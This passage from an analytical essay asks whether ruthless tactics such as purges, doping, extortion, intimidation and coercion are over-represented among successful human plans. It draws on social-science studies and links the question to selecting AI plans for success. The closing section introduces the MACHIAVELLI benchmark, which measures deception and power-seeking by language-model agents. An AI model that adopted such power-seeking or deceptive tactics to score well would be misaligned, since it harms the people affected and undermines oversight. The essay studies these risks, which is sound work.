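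Other critics dispute the division of campaigns into violent and nonviolent. Many campaigns on the nonviolent list included rioting, arson or fights with the police. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) call this unarmed collective violence, and in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 they found that riots were associated with a greater chance of political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin (2020) added campaigns that he thought the original list had missed, separated out those with unarmed violence, and disputed the claim that strictly nonviolent campaigns do best. If these critics are right, the evidence counts against armed struggle but shows little about whether unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, helps or harms a campaign.

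Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. In a 2020 *Journal of Democracy* article, Chenoweth extended the list to 2019 and found that they had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. She suggests that governments have learned to divide and discredit movements, and that recent campaigns have been smaller and have relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to organise online. More of them have also had a violent fringe.

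The success rate of violent campaigns fell even more steeply, to about 8 per cent since 2010. The likelihood ratio for violence therefore fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, although the recent figures rest on far fewer campaigns. Later uprisings are hard to classify as violent or nonviolent. In Nepal in September 2025, crowds without guns set fire to the parliament building after police had killed protesters, and the prime minister resigned within two days of the killings.

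Strikes and boycotts are nonviolent, but they harm people, often on purpose, and illegal marches break rules. In Chenoweth and Stephan's figures, organised killing tends to do worse than mass disruption at bringing down a government. The figures don't show how either method compares with patient negotiation.

### Staying in power

A ruler who already holds office faces a different task from a crowd that wants him out. The greatest threat to him usually comes from inside his own government. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, such as soldiers and ministers, removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

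In Svolik's account, a dictator begins by sharing power with allies who could overthrow him. He can try to take a little more power, for instance by replacing a general with a loyal cousin. The allies cannot see exactly what he is doing, and rebelling is dangerous for them too, so they may not act. If they do rebel, he may lose everything. If he succeeds often enough, as Stalin did in the 1920s, no ally can credibly threaten him any longer, and he may rule until he dies.

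Removing rivals therefore widens the range of outcomes. It might shorten the average dictator's rule and still be common to almost all those who last thirty years. The invented tactic that lowered the average score but widened the spread followed the same pattern.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues describe a related advantage in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader depends on a coalition whose support is enough to keep them in office. If the coalition is small and many outsiders would join it, the leader can buy each member's loyalty with private rewards, and each member fears being replaced. Dismissing a powerful supporter leaves fewer people to pay and frightens the rest. A leader who needs the votes of millions cannot bribe them all, so has to offer roads, schools or peace.

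Direct evidence on purges is harder to interpret. Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson (2018) found that among leaders who survived a failed coup, those who then purged their opponents tended to stay in office longer. But Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found that dictators purge mainly when their rivals are temporarily too weak to resist. Some of the leaders who purged may therefore have lasted longer because they were already secure.

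The likelihood ratio for removing rivals is probably above 1 when the goal is to keep a dictator in office, and higher still when the goal is very long rule, though years in office are a partly circular measure of success. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that leaders last longest when they depend on a small coalition that lives on private rewards, and that this arrangement also gives them the least reason to make the country prosper. There may be a similar contrast between political success and prosperity, on a smaller scale, in India. Vaishnav cites a study which found that constituencies represented by a politician with a pending criminal case had significantly slower economic growth.

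## Careers inside organizations, science and sport

A manager who wants promotion has to satisfy bosses and colleagues rather than voters or soldiers. Some chief executives bully people, but a survey of those already at the top can't show whether they were bullies from the start or became bullies once nobody could punish them, as Acton feared. To find out, researchers have to assess people before their careers begin and find them again years later.

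### Disagreeable students, fourteen years later

Psychologists call people disagreeable if they tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, traced former students of American universities who had filled in personality questionnaires about 14 years earlier. In the first of two studies, 457 people reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second study covered 214 others and also had two to four co-workers rate each of them.

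Disagreeable students had gained no more power than agreeable ones. A difference of one standard deviation in disagreeableness predicted a difference of only 0.045 standard deviations in power in the first study and 0.020 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. For extraversion, the figures were 0.25 and 0.24. Disagreeable people did no better among men, in large organisations, or in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish.

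The second study suggests why. The participants rated their own behavior at work, and their co-workers rated it too. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with disagreeableness 14 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 |
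| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and people who intimidated others tended to have more power. But disagreeable people were also less generous, and generous people tended to have more power too. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Researchers measured personality long before they measured power, so power cannot have caused the personality scores. The link between aggression and power is less secure, because raters judged both at the same time. People may intimidate others because they already have power, and colleagues may see a powerful person's manner as more forceful. Participants also named the co-workers who rated them, and bullies would presumably leave out their victims.

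The first study's result is near zero, but its margin of error still allows for some effect. If disagreeableness and power both follow bell curves, the most disagreeable tenth of people could make up anywhere from 9 to 15 per cent of the most powerful tenth, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio between about 0.9 and 1.6.

It is harder to judge whether disagreeableness helps people reach the very top. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that moderately disagreeable people did best, but they did not report whether disagreeable people's results varied more. If the 46 most disagreeable people in the first study had the same average power as everyone else but a spread 1.3 times as wide, about three of them, instead of one, would score more than two standard deviations above the mean, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants were also still in their thirties or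 early forties, when few people run large companies.

### Psychopathic traits and the desire for power

Psychopathic traits are closer to the severe end of ruthlessness. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier research on these traits and leadership. According to Medical News Today, it used 92 datasets and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Harms added that such leaders make no difference to a company's profits, though "their subordinates will still hate them".

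The average combines different results for men and women. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that organisations penalise women who behave in stereotypically male ways, while failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. They also think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a true psychopath. For men, then, the likelihood ratio for becoming a leader is probably a little above 1. But someone who "becomes a leader" in this kind of research may only have impressed a small group rather than run a company.

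A desire for power may help a manager's career more when it comes with self-restraint. In 1982, David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis reported on managers at the American telephone company AT&T who had written short stories about ambiguous pictures early in their careers. Coders looked for signs of a desire for power and a desire for friendship in the stories, and took frequent use of the word "not" as a sign of self-restraint. Managers with at least a moderate desire for power, little need for friendship and a lot of self-restraint had risen further than other managers 8 and 16 years later. The pattern did not hold for managers in technical jobs.

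These managers wanted influence, but that doesn't mean they threatened anyone or took control they did not need. Later research has not consistently confirmed the pattern. Wolff and Keith (2019), in *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas but have an inconsistent association with leadership evaluation*, listed 26 samples that tested such unconscious motives in leaders, and could draw no overall conclusion. Almost all the later studies either contradicted the early finding that leaders do better with little need for friendship or gave mixed results. Researchers had also measured the desire for power in ten different ways.

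Wolff and Keith ran an experiment in which 201 people played a version of the board game *Settlers of Catan*. Players could use oil to expand faster, but this risked spills that damaged the island for others. Those who said they wanted power in order to feel superior caused more spills. Other players rated them no better or worse as leaders, but gave slightly higher ratings to those who valued good relationships. However, players tended to see selfish people as taking the lead, which raised their ratings a little. The players hardly knew one another and the game lasted about 75 minutes, so nobody had time to lose allies by behaving badly.

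### Agreeableness and pay

Disagreeable people seem to earn more, especially if they are men. Judge, Livingston and Hurst found this across four studies in *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (2012). The Wall Street Journal reports that men who scored below average on agreeableness earned about 18 per cent more than other men, or $9,772 a year. For women the gap was about 5 per cent, or $1,828. In their own summary, the researchers say that the benefit comes from being moderately disagreeable, and they attribute the difference between the sexes to the expectation that men will be tough.

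Pay and power are different measures of success. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a well-paid lawyer who has little power in her firm. Someone who bargains hard over salary may gain money without gaining influence, and someone who cares less about colleagues may care more about money. Judge's third study fits the second explanation. According to The Psychologist, agreeable people in that study had stronger social networks, were more satisfied with life and reported less stress.

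An average income gap of 18 per cent could make less agreeable men especially common among the highest earners. Suppose that men's incomes follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, and that disagreeableness multiplies income by 1.18 at every level. The less agreeable half of men would then make up about 60 per cent of the top tenth of earners and about 65 per cent of the top hundredth. But if only moderately disagreeable men benefit, the most ruthless may gain nothing. A low score on an agreeableness questionnaire is also weak evidence of ruthlessness, since it can mean only that a man argues in meetings and refuses to work late as a favour.

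### Generous people at the bottom and the top

In *Give and Take* (2013), Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, divides people into givers, who help others without expecting a return, takers, who try to get more than they give, and matchers, who trade favours evenly. He argues that givers are over-represented among both the worst and the best performers, while takers and matchers are more often in between.

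One of Grant's main examples is Francis Flynn's 2003 study of 161 engineers at an American telecommunications company. The engineers reported how they exchanged favours, and Flynn compared their answers with their productivity and their standing among colleagues. Engineers who gave much more help than they received had higher status but got less of their own work done. Those who frequently exchanged favours had higher status and were also more productive. Grant describes givers as being at both the top and the bottom of the productivity ranking. He reports similar patterns among salespeople in North Carolina and medical students in Belgium.

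If Grant is right that generosity widens the spread of results, selecting only the best performers would favour generous people. For example, suppose a third of employees are givers, who perform as well on average as everyone else but with a standard deviation 1.3 times as large. Givers would then make up about 58 per cent of those who score more than two of the other employees' standard deviations above the average. Ruthless plans could be overrepresented among the most successful for the same reason, if their results also vary more widely.

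Flynn's study is weak evidence for a general rule about careers, though. It covered one company at one time, and the top tenth of 161 engineers is 16 people. Success could also lead to giving, since the best engineers get more requests for help and can answer them without hurting their own work. Flynn's result concerns how often people trade favours as well as how much they give, and an engineer who does many favours and calls in nearly as many looks more like one of Grant's matchers than a giver. Takers need not be ruthless either, since people can ask for more help than they give without breaking any rule or threatening anyone.

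### From a person's traits to a plan's tactics

Disagreeableness, psychopathic tendencies and the desire for power are traits of people, and each trait tends to bring several behaviors with it. In Anderson's second study, the disagreeable people tended to be aggressive and also to have poor relationships, which worked against them. A plan is a list of steps, which can include threatening one rival and treating everyone else generously. Such a plan might keep the benefit of aggression and avoid much of the damage to relationships.

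Anderson and colleagues found that among equally caring people, those who behaved more aggressively tended to have more power. A quantilizer with a base distribution of plans for getting promoted might therefore favour plans that mix intimidation with kindness, even though it would gain nothing by choosing the plans of disagreeable people. The estimate is weak evidence for a causal effect, because colleagues rated behaviour and power at the same time. A bully's kindness may also work less well on colleagues who have seen the bullying.

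When other people decide who advances, how much a tactic hurts someone's career depends on what those people notice. Anderson believes that strong alliances help people gain power in all areas of life (Medical Xpress, 2020). If so, aggression would hinder people well beyond the office by damaging their alliances. Allies matter less in a sprint or a citation count, and researchers there can look for specific forbidden acts rather than for unpleasant people.

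### Doping among athletes

In 2011, Rolf Ulrich and his colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Athletics Championships and the Pan Arab Games in Doha, and published the results in 2018. They estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan Arab Games had doped in the past year. Official tests were positive for only 0.5 and 3.6 per cent, respectively, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood-boosting drugs.

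Few athletes would admit to doping in an ordinary interview, so the survey used a method that conceals what any one answer means. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version. The athlete rolls a die that nobody else can see, and the result decides whether he responds to a statement that he has doped or to one that he never has. Either way he says only "true" or "not true". If the die picks the first statement with probability p, and a share d of athletes have doped, the share who say "true" is

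t = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

The researchers know p and observe t, so they can work out d without knowing who doped. For instance, if p = 5/6, 43.3 per cent answering "true" implies that 40 per cent have doped. Ulrich's team used a variant in which the alternative was a harmless question. In all these methods, athletes who misread the instructions or answer without thinking distort the estimate.

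Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) challenged these figures in *Hidden figures*, with results from a second survey method used with athletes at the same two events. This method gave much lower estimates, and it estimated that doping was more common at the World Championships than at the Pan Arab Games. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) then compared the two methods in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*.

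Which event had more doping matters more here than the exact percentages. The World Championships are the stronger competition, so one might expect more doping there if it gave a large advantage. The original estimates were lower for the World Championships, but athletes at the two events came from different countries with different testing regimes.

A comparison with weaker athletes gives a higher ratio. Dietz and colleagues questioned about 3,000 triathletes indirectly, most of them amateurs, and estimated that 13 per cent had doped in the past year. If that were the base rate and 43.6 per cent the share among winners, the likelihood ratio would be about 5. But triathlon is a different sport, and amateurs have less reason to dope whether or not it works, because little money depends on their results.

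Counts based on failed tests are even harder to compare. Doping was 1.3 times as common at the Pan Arab Games as at the World Championships according to the survey estimates, but seven times as common according to positive tests. A test detects only what is in an athlete's body that day, while the survey asked about a whole year. Athletes with good doctors also know when to stop doping in order to pass a test.

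The best-known figure about sprinters has the same problems. In the mid-2010s, sports writers often repeated that 21 of the 30 fastest men's 100-metre times belonged to men who had broken a doping rule at some point, and that Usain Bolt had run the other nine. The 30 times belong to only about half a dozen men, so the count can't show that nearly every top sprinter dopes. The offences also varied. Justin Gatlin served a four-year ban after testing positive for testosterone, while Yohan Blake served three months for a stimulant. Gatlin ran his best time five years after his ban ended, and Tyson Gay ran his four years before his positive test, so neither man's offence shows whether he was doping when he ran it.

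No one knows what share of slower sprinters would fail the same tests, and leading athletes face many more of them. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing under the World Anti-Doping Code* explains that American athletes in the highest-risk sports typically give the most samples and have to be available for testing for an hour every day. They can be banned for missing tests as well as failing them. The paper's survey found that doping was no more common in high-risk sports than in others, perhaps because the extra testing deters it.

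The likelihood ratio for doping among elite athletes is therefore probably above 1 where drugs work and testers rarely catch anyone, but nobody has measured it well. Doping transfers to plans more easily than a personality trait does, because a training plan can include a course of injections whatever the athlete's character. If most rival plans in the base distribution are nearly as good, even a small gain in speed could move the plan into the top fraction.

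### Retractions among the most cited scientists

When a journal withdraws a paper because of fraud or serious error, it publishes a retraction. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions among highly cited authors* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) matched 39,468 retractions to a database of highly cited scientists, roughly the top 2 per cent in each subfield, leaving out cases where only the publisher was at fault. Of the 217,097 scientists with the most cited careers, 3.3 per cent had at least one retraction, compared with 13.8 per cent of the top 1,000.

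Scientists with a retraction were thus about 4.7 times as likely as their highly cited peers to reach the top 1,000. The most cited scientists publish a great deal, and each paper is another chance of a retraction, so the ratio alone doesn't show that cutting corners helps people get there.

The published data allow a rough test of how much a scientist's output explains their chance of having a paper retracted. If every paper carries the same small risk, a scientist with twice as many papers is about twice as likely to have had one retracted. The highly cited scientists without a retraction had a median of 160 papers, and the middle half of them had between 100 and 253. Given that distribution, equal risk per paper would result in a median of about 257 papers for scientists with a retraction. The actual median was 270. Among the scientists who were most cited in 2023 alone, the predicted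 median was about 266 and the actual median was 228. So within these groups, the link between output and retractions is about what one would expect if prolific authors were no more careless or dishonest per paper than the others.

Output alone could explain the 13.8 per cent only if the top 1,000 averaged about 4.4 times as many papers as the whole group, or roughly 900 each, which is a lot even for the head of a large laboratory. But retractions are also more common in some fields, and about 5 per cent of highly cited scientists in clinical medicine and biomedical research have one. If all of the top 1,000 worked in those fields, they would need only 2.9 times the average output, or about 600 papers each. Field and output together could therefore explain the full 13.8 per cent.

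Highly cited scientists also publish more papers, which makes comparing them with ordinary scientists even more misleading. At the same risk per paper, a scientist with ten papers would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of a retraction. Highly cited scientists would then be about twenty times as likely to have one, even if they were just as honest.

Dividing by the number of papers can also hide misconduct, because a high output may itself come from bending rules. Ioannidis and colleagues mention department heads who receive authorship as an honour. If they gain citations from papers they did not work on, dividing by their number of papers removes part of the effect that the comparison was meant to find.

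More readers check famous papers, so these papers should be retracted more often. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, note that leading journals have the highest retraction rates, although competition for space in those journals could also tempt more people to cheat. Retraction then lowers some offenders' standing. Lu and colleagues found that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year after a retraction, except when authors had reported the error themselves. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* finds that several authors with many retractions were highly cited over their whole careers, but only a minority of them were still highly cited in the latest year.

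Some lists of winners exclude offenders. The company Clarivate now leaves anyone with a retracted paper off its annual list of highly cited researchers. Anyone who used that list to study misconduct would find a likelihood ratio of zero for retractions, however much misconduct had helped people before they were caught.

A retraction is also an imperfect sign of rule-bending. Some retractions follow honest mistakes, and an author who asks a journal to withdraw a flawed paper is behaving well. Even when a paper is fraudulent, some co-authors may not have known. Much fraud also goes undetected. The true share of highly cited scientists who have committed fraud could therefore be far higher or lower than the share with a retraction.

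For plans, it matters whether the retracted work made these scientists successful, and mostly it did not. Half of the highly cited scientists with a retraction had received 25 or fewer citations to their retracted papers, and only 230 of the 217,097 owed more than 5 per cent of their citations to retracted papers. Some of the unretracted work that made them successful may still be fraud that nobody has caught.

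## Which tasks reward ruthless tactics

Violent campaigns against governments have lately succeeded about a quarter as often as nonviolent ones, yet ignoring the licensing rules may have been the only way to build a company like Uber. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks. Five features of a task seem to matter most:

1. whether success means beating rivals or producing something
2. whether the parties will meet again
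3. how likely and how costly punishment is
4. whether the plan needs other people's willing help
5. whether early gains in control make later steps easier

Nobody has measured all five across a wide range of tasks, so the list organises the evidence and is not a tested theory.

### Beating rivals or producing something

Suppose a baker spends a morning spoiling a competitor's flour, and as a result she bakes 10 fewer loaves and he bakes 30 fewer. The sabotage hurts her plan if success means baking a lot of bread, but helps it if success means baking more than he does, because she gains 20 loaves relative to him.

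Sabotage also helps the saboteur less when there are more rivals. If one of twenty bakers in town sabotages another, the other eighteen pick up some of the victim's customers without doing anything. Similarly, the attacks in the Italian mayoral race mainly helped a third candidate. Contests should therefore favour aggression most when there is one prize and only two serious contenders.

### Meeting again

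Game theorists study repeated dealings with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the usual points for the first player:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

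Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played every other, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament.

Tit-for-tat succeeded even though, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out, it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects scores 204 points to tit-for-tat's 199, but two copies of tit-for-tat score 600 each. In a field of three tit-for-tats and one defector, each tit-for-tat therefore totals 1,399 points and the defector 612. A knockout tournament, in which only the winner of each match advanced, would have rewarded the defector.

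The result also depends on whether the other entrants retaliate. If two programs that always cooperate replace two of the tit-for-tats, the defector scores 1,000 points against each cooperator and finishes with 2,204, well ahead of tit-for-tat's 1,399.

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments: don't try to outscore the other player, don't defect first, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever.

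### Extortion

In 2012 the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that ignore the first piece of advice. An extortion strategy looks only at the previous round and cooperates with carefully chosen probabilities. These force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. In one version, the extortioner's gain above the 1 point for mutual defection is always twice the opponent's:

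extortioner's average − 1 = 2 × (opponent's average − 1)

The opponent scores highest against an extortioner by cooperating every time, and *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that this gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. With the usual points, the extortioner then averages 3.5 a round and the opponent 2.25.

The equation also shows when extortion fails. When two extortioners meet, each must gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they average 1 point. When an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, which keeps the two scores equal in a long match, both again average 1 point. An extortioner also cannot affect matches it does not play in, as *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) observes, so cooperators elsewhere still collect 3 points a round. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies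 demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that populations of extortioners evolve into less coercive strategies.

Extortion therefore needs a victim who has to keep playing and who cares only about his own points. Such victims exist in the laboratory, where one test found that extortion outperformed generosity (*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, 2015). A small supplier with one customer is in much the same position.

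### When niceness stops winning

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the largest test of Axelrod's advice, with about 45,600 tournaments whose entrants were drawn at random from 195 strategies. Tit-for-tat was no longer among the best. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), it typically finished about a third of the way down the field in standard tournaments.

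Cooperation still helped in those standard tournaments, which had a fixed number of rounds and no errors. More cooperative programs tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the winners nearly always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. Many of the top programs had learned by trial and error, and earlier work found that these programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that extortion strategies rank low because they try to exploit everyone and cannot return to cooperation with an opponent who resists. Axelrod had warned players against being envious or too clever, but Glynatsi and colleagues advise them to "be a little envious" and drop the warning about cleverness.

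Several conditions made niceness less useful:

- **Known endings.** Two programs that defect in the last two rounds, when nobody has time to retaliate, were among the top 15 in standard tournaments.
- **Errors.** When chance reversed up to a tenth of moves, the more cooperative programs tended to rank lower, again with a correlation of about 0.3.
- **Short matches.** Defectors dominated once the chance that a match would end after any given round reached about one in ten.

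A short calculation suggests that defection should succeed only in even shorter matches. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gets 5 points instead of 3, but must accept 0 instead of 3 in the next round to restore cooperation. He gains on average only if the chance of a next round is below two-thirds. But defectors did well in much longer matches, probably because many of the 195 programs retaliate slowly or not at all.

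We can't get a likelihood ratio for human plans from the tournaments, because researchers wrote many of the programs to illustrate a point, and the trained ones had practised against many of their opponents. Only the direction of the effect carries over to human plans. For example, a plan to sell one used car to a stranger gives more scope for cheating than a plan to run a garage in a village.

### Punishment and willing help

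Punishment lowers a tactic's likelihood ratio by stopping plans that use it. Suppose a tactic raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent when nobody punishes it, a ratio of 1.5. If punishment stops a third of the plans that use the tactic, their chance of success falls back to 20 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.

A harsher penalty lowers the ratio further only if the measure of success counts the penalty. If a town scores fundraising plans by the money they bring in, a fraudulent appeal ranks equally high whether its organisers later face a fine or ten years in prison. Harsh penalties should still make the tactic rarer in the base distribution, because people want to avoid prison. But those who still propose it may be the ones most likely to escape punishment, like the dictators who purge rivals only when the rivals are weak. The tactic could then have a low base rate and a high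 likelihood ratio.

Ruthlessness usually hurts plans that need willing help. If a plan needs ten volunteers and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying to the end, all ten stay 60 per cent of the time. If the leader's bullying lowers each volunteer's chance to 90 per cent, all ten stay only 35 per cent of the time. With fifty volunteers, the bullying leader is about one-fifteenth as likely to keep them all as a leader who doesn't bully. The small harms compound across volunteers, just as the murderous shortcut's small benefits compound across later steps. This is consistent with the success of nonviolent campaigns, which depend on large crowds.

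Fear works better when the person using it can check what others do. A landlord can see whether a tenant has moved out, but a manager cannot easily tell whether a frightened engineer is keeping her best idea to herself.

### Robert Moses and the power to build

A task with a harmless goal can still reward power-seeking if gaining control makes later steps easier, especially when the goal is large. Robert Moses, who never won an election, dominated public building in New York from 1934 to 1968. Metropolis' *Rethinking Robert Moses* credits him with seven major bridges, 627 miles of highways and parkways, and 20,000 acres of city parkland.

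Moses worked mainly through public authorities, which sell bonds to build something and repay them from tolls. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *Triborough Bridge*, tolls on that bridge were supposed to end once it had paid for itself. But an authority that paid off its debts would cease to exist, as Zack Friedman explains in an essay on Moses, so it had to keep starting projects and issuing new bonds to stay in existence. The bonds also protected Moses legally, because the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Politicians therefore could not easily take back powers that he had written into agreements with bondholders.

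*The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974) describes how Moses's Triborough authority paid out about a million dollars a year in legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations retainers, which he distributed to political leaders according to their importance. Banks, unions and contractors also gained from his projects. When he demanded that a new mayor reappoint him, the mayor could not risk letting him resign. Courts treated an authority's records as private, so few outsiders could see how this worked.

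Moses did not need this machinery to build the early parks. He had federal relief money, able designers and a gift for speed. Eleven huge swimming pools opened in the summer of 1936, when the Triborough Bridge had just begun to collect tolls. According to Glazer's *The Mosaic Persuasion*, Moses rebuilt Bryant Park in about nine months in 1934, while its later reconstruction took four years.

The highways are a harder case. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), Ballon and Jackson argue that Moses followed federal priorities, often had to compromise and exaggerated his own power. Jackson points out that Los Angeles built 900 miles of highways, more than New York. In *Robert Moses and Racism*, Barkan criticises Caro for neglecting other cities, where planners drove expressways through neighbourhoods at the same time. Evidently, American cities could build expressways without an official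 who had entrenched personal power. But Los Angeles had more open land, so the comparison doesn't show that an ordinary official could have built as much in New York.

Comparing New York under Moses with the city before and after him gives more support to the idea that his power helped the city build. Caro concedes that the city failed to build what it needed before and after Moses, under both reforming and corrupt mayors. Glazer finds that it added almost no major public works in the fifty years after Moses lost power. However, federal funding and public attitudes to demolition also changed, so his departure does not fully explain the slowdown.

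Moses evicted about 250,000 people for highways alone, by Caro's count. Any large road through a crowded city displaces people, so the task required some evictions. But he could have evicted fewer people by choosing other routes, and he could have improved the poor provision for those evicted by spending more on rehousing.

Moses therefore probably did not need his control over money and offices to build any single park, but it probably helped him build so much for so long. Caro thinks Moses at first wanted power for his projects and later chose projects for the power they would bring. If so, part of his later power-seeking did nothing for the city, though it would still have looked successful to anyone who measured success in miles of road.

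Even this control depended on allies. When Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the Triborough authority into a larger transport agency in 1968, his brother ran the bank that represented Triborough's bondholders, and the bank settled its lawsuit against the merger.

### The last cases of smallpox

The campaign to eradicate smallpox had an even more benign goal and a stricter target. In its final years, workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. A programme that aims for no cases anywhere cannot accept a family's refusal to be vaccinated if the family might carry the disease to the next village, whereas one that aims to vaccinate 80 per cent of a district can.

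The historian Paul Greenough (1995) found that American doctors working for the World Health Organization intimidated local health officials and sometimes used force during the smallpox campaign in South Asia between 1973 and 1975. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* recounts that health officials went to a tribal household in Bihar, India, with police in 1975. Greenough concluded that coercion contained outbreaks in the short run but caused resentment and may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

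Other historians put more weight on persuasion. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes negotiation with local people and officials as the rule and force as the exception. According to the same account, WHO staff risked a violent backlash if they used force on their own, so they planned forcible vaccinations with politicians, soldiers and police. Everyone involved later played down these links, which is a reason to doubt any estimate of how often force was used.

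Force was not necessary everywhere. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, the American epidemiologist William Foege thought that people in Nigeria took part mostly because they trusted their leaders. The official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that some of the most effective isolation took place among scattered tribal peoples in Africa and Asia. They often housed a patient separately with a carer who had already survived smallpox.

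Coercion may have helped to end particular outbreaks in South Asia, as Greenough believed. Nobody knows how many of those outbreaks persuasion would have ended only a few days later, or how many families hid a patient because they feared a raid. Coercion also looked less harmful than it was because the smallpox workers, like the programs that defected in the last two rounds, did not expect to come back once they had eradicated the disease. Other health workers would come back, and would face any distrust the coercion had caused. The smallpox workers had faced such distrust themselves. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how India's coercive family planning campaign made people wary of smallpox vaccinators.

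Some of the harsh acts may not have contributed to success, because large plans have many chances to include one. If a health team uses force in one village in a thousand, a plan for ten villages has about a 1 per cent chance of including any force, and a plan for a thousand villages has about a 63 per cent chance. Lists of great achievements will therefore contain many plans with at least one ruthless step, even if none of those steps helped.

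### Proving a theorem

A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has little use for threats, because hurting a rival or frightening the people who check the proof does not make it valid. Extra assistants or computers may help, so gathering resources could have a ratio somewhat above 1, but control over other people's careers should help little.

Ruthless tactics can help when success means getting credit rather than solving a problem. In 1539 Niccolò Tartaglia gave Girolamo Cardano his method for solving cubic equations after Cardano, by Tartaglia's account, swore to keep it secret. Cardano published it in 1545, and although he named Tartaglia, people still call it Cardano's formula. Breaking the promise added to Cardano's fame but didn't help solve the equation.

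### The hospital again

The town that wants a new hospital has a task somewhere between a theorem and an election. It needs money, which somebody has to give or lose. The five features affect its four plans differently:

| Feature | Honest appeal | Inflated appeal | Pressure campaign | Board takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Can raise new money | Can raise new money | Can raise new money | Takes money from the hospice |
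| Meeting again | Donors may give again | Donors may discover the lie | Firms remember the threat | Hospice donors may leave |
| Punishment | None | Prosecution, if someone checks | Complaints and bad publicity | A slow, uncertain lawsuit |
| Willing help | Essential | Essential until the lie comes out | Less important for the firms it threatens | Needed mainly from board members |
| Control | Little | Little | Some, if the list remains a threat | A lasting hold on funds and seats |

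The inflated appeal has an advantage if the town counts only the money that arrives this month, because the imaginary benefactor leads donors to give more and most will learn the truth too late to affect the score. The lie hurts the plan if the town instead counts whether the hospital is open and solvent in ten years, because the hospital will need those donors again. The pressure campaign has a similar weakness, although a firm that depends on local customers may keep paying.

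Whether selection favors the takeover depends most on the size of the fundraising target. If households and firms can easily afford the building, a good honest appeal will reach the threshold without the risk of a lawsuit. If they can afford only half of it, the takeover may be the only one of the four plans that passes, because it can draw on the hospice's reserves.

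## What happens when AI systems are selected for success

Experimenters can give a language model a task, choose how to score success, rerun the task with a stricter threshold and read every message the model writes. Historians cannot rerun the career of Robert Moses or read every plan he considered. Several groups have now scored or trained models for success and measured the effect on their conduct.

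### Games that people wrote

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced the first large test of this kind, MACHIAVELLI. It is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) built from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games that people wrote as entertainment. In each scene the player picks an action from a short list, and the game awards points for certain achievements. Pan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to label more than half a million scenes for deception, injury, gains in power and other harms, so that they could compare each player's conduct with that of a player who chose at random.

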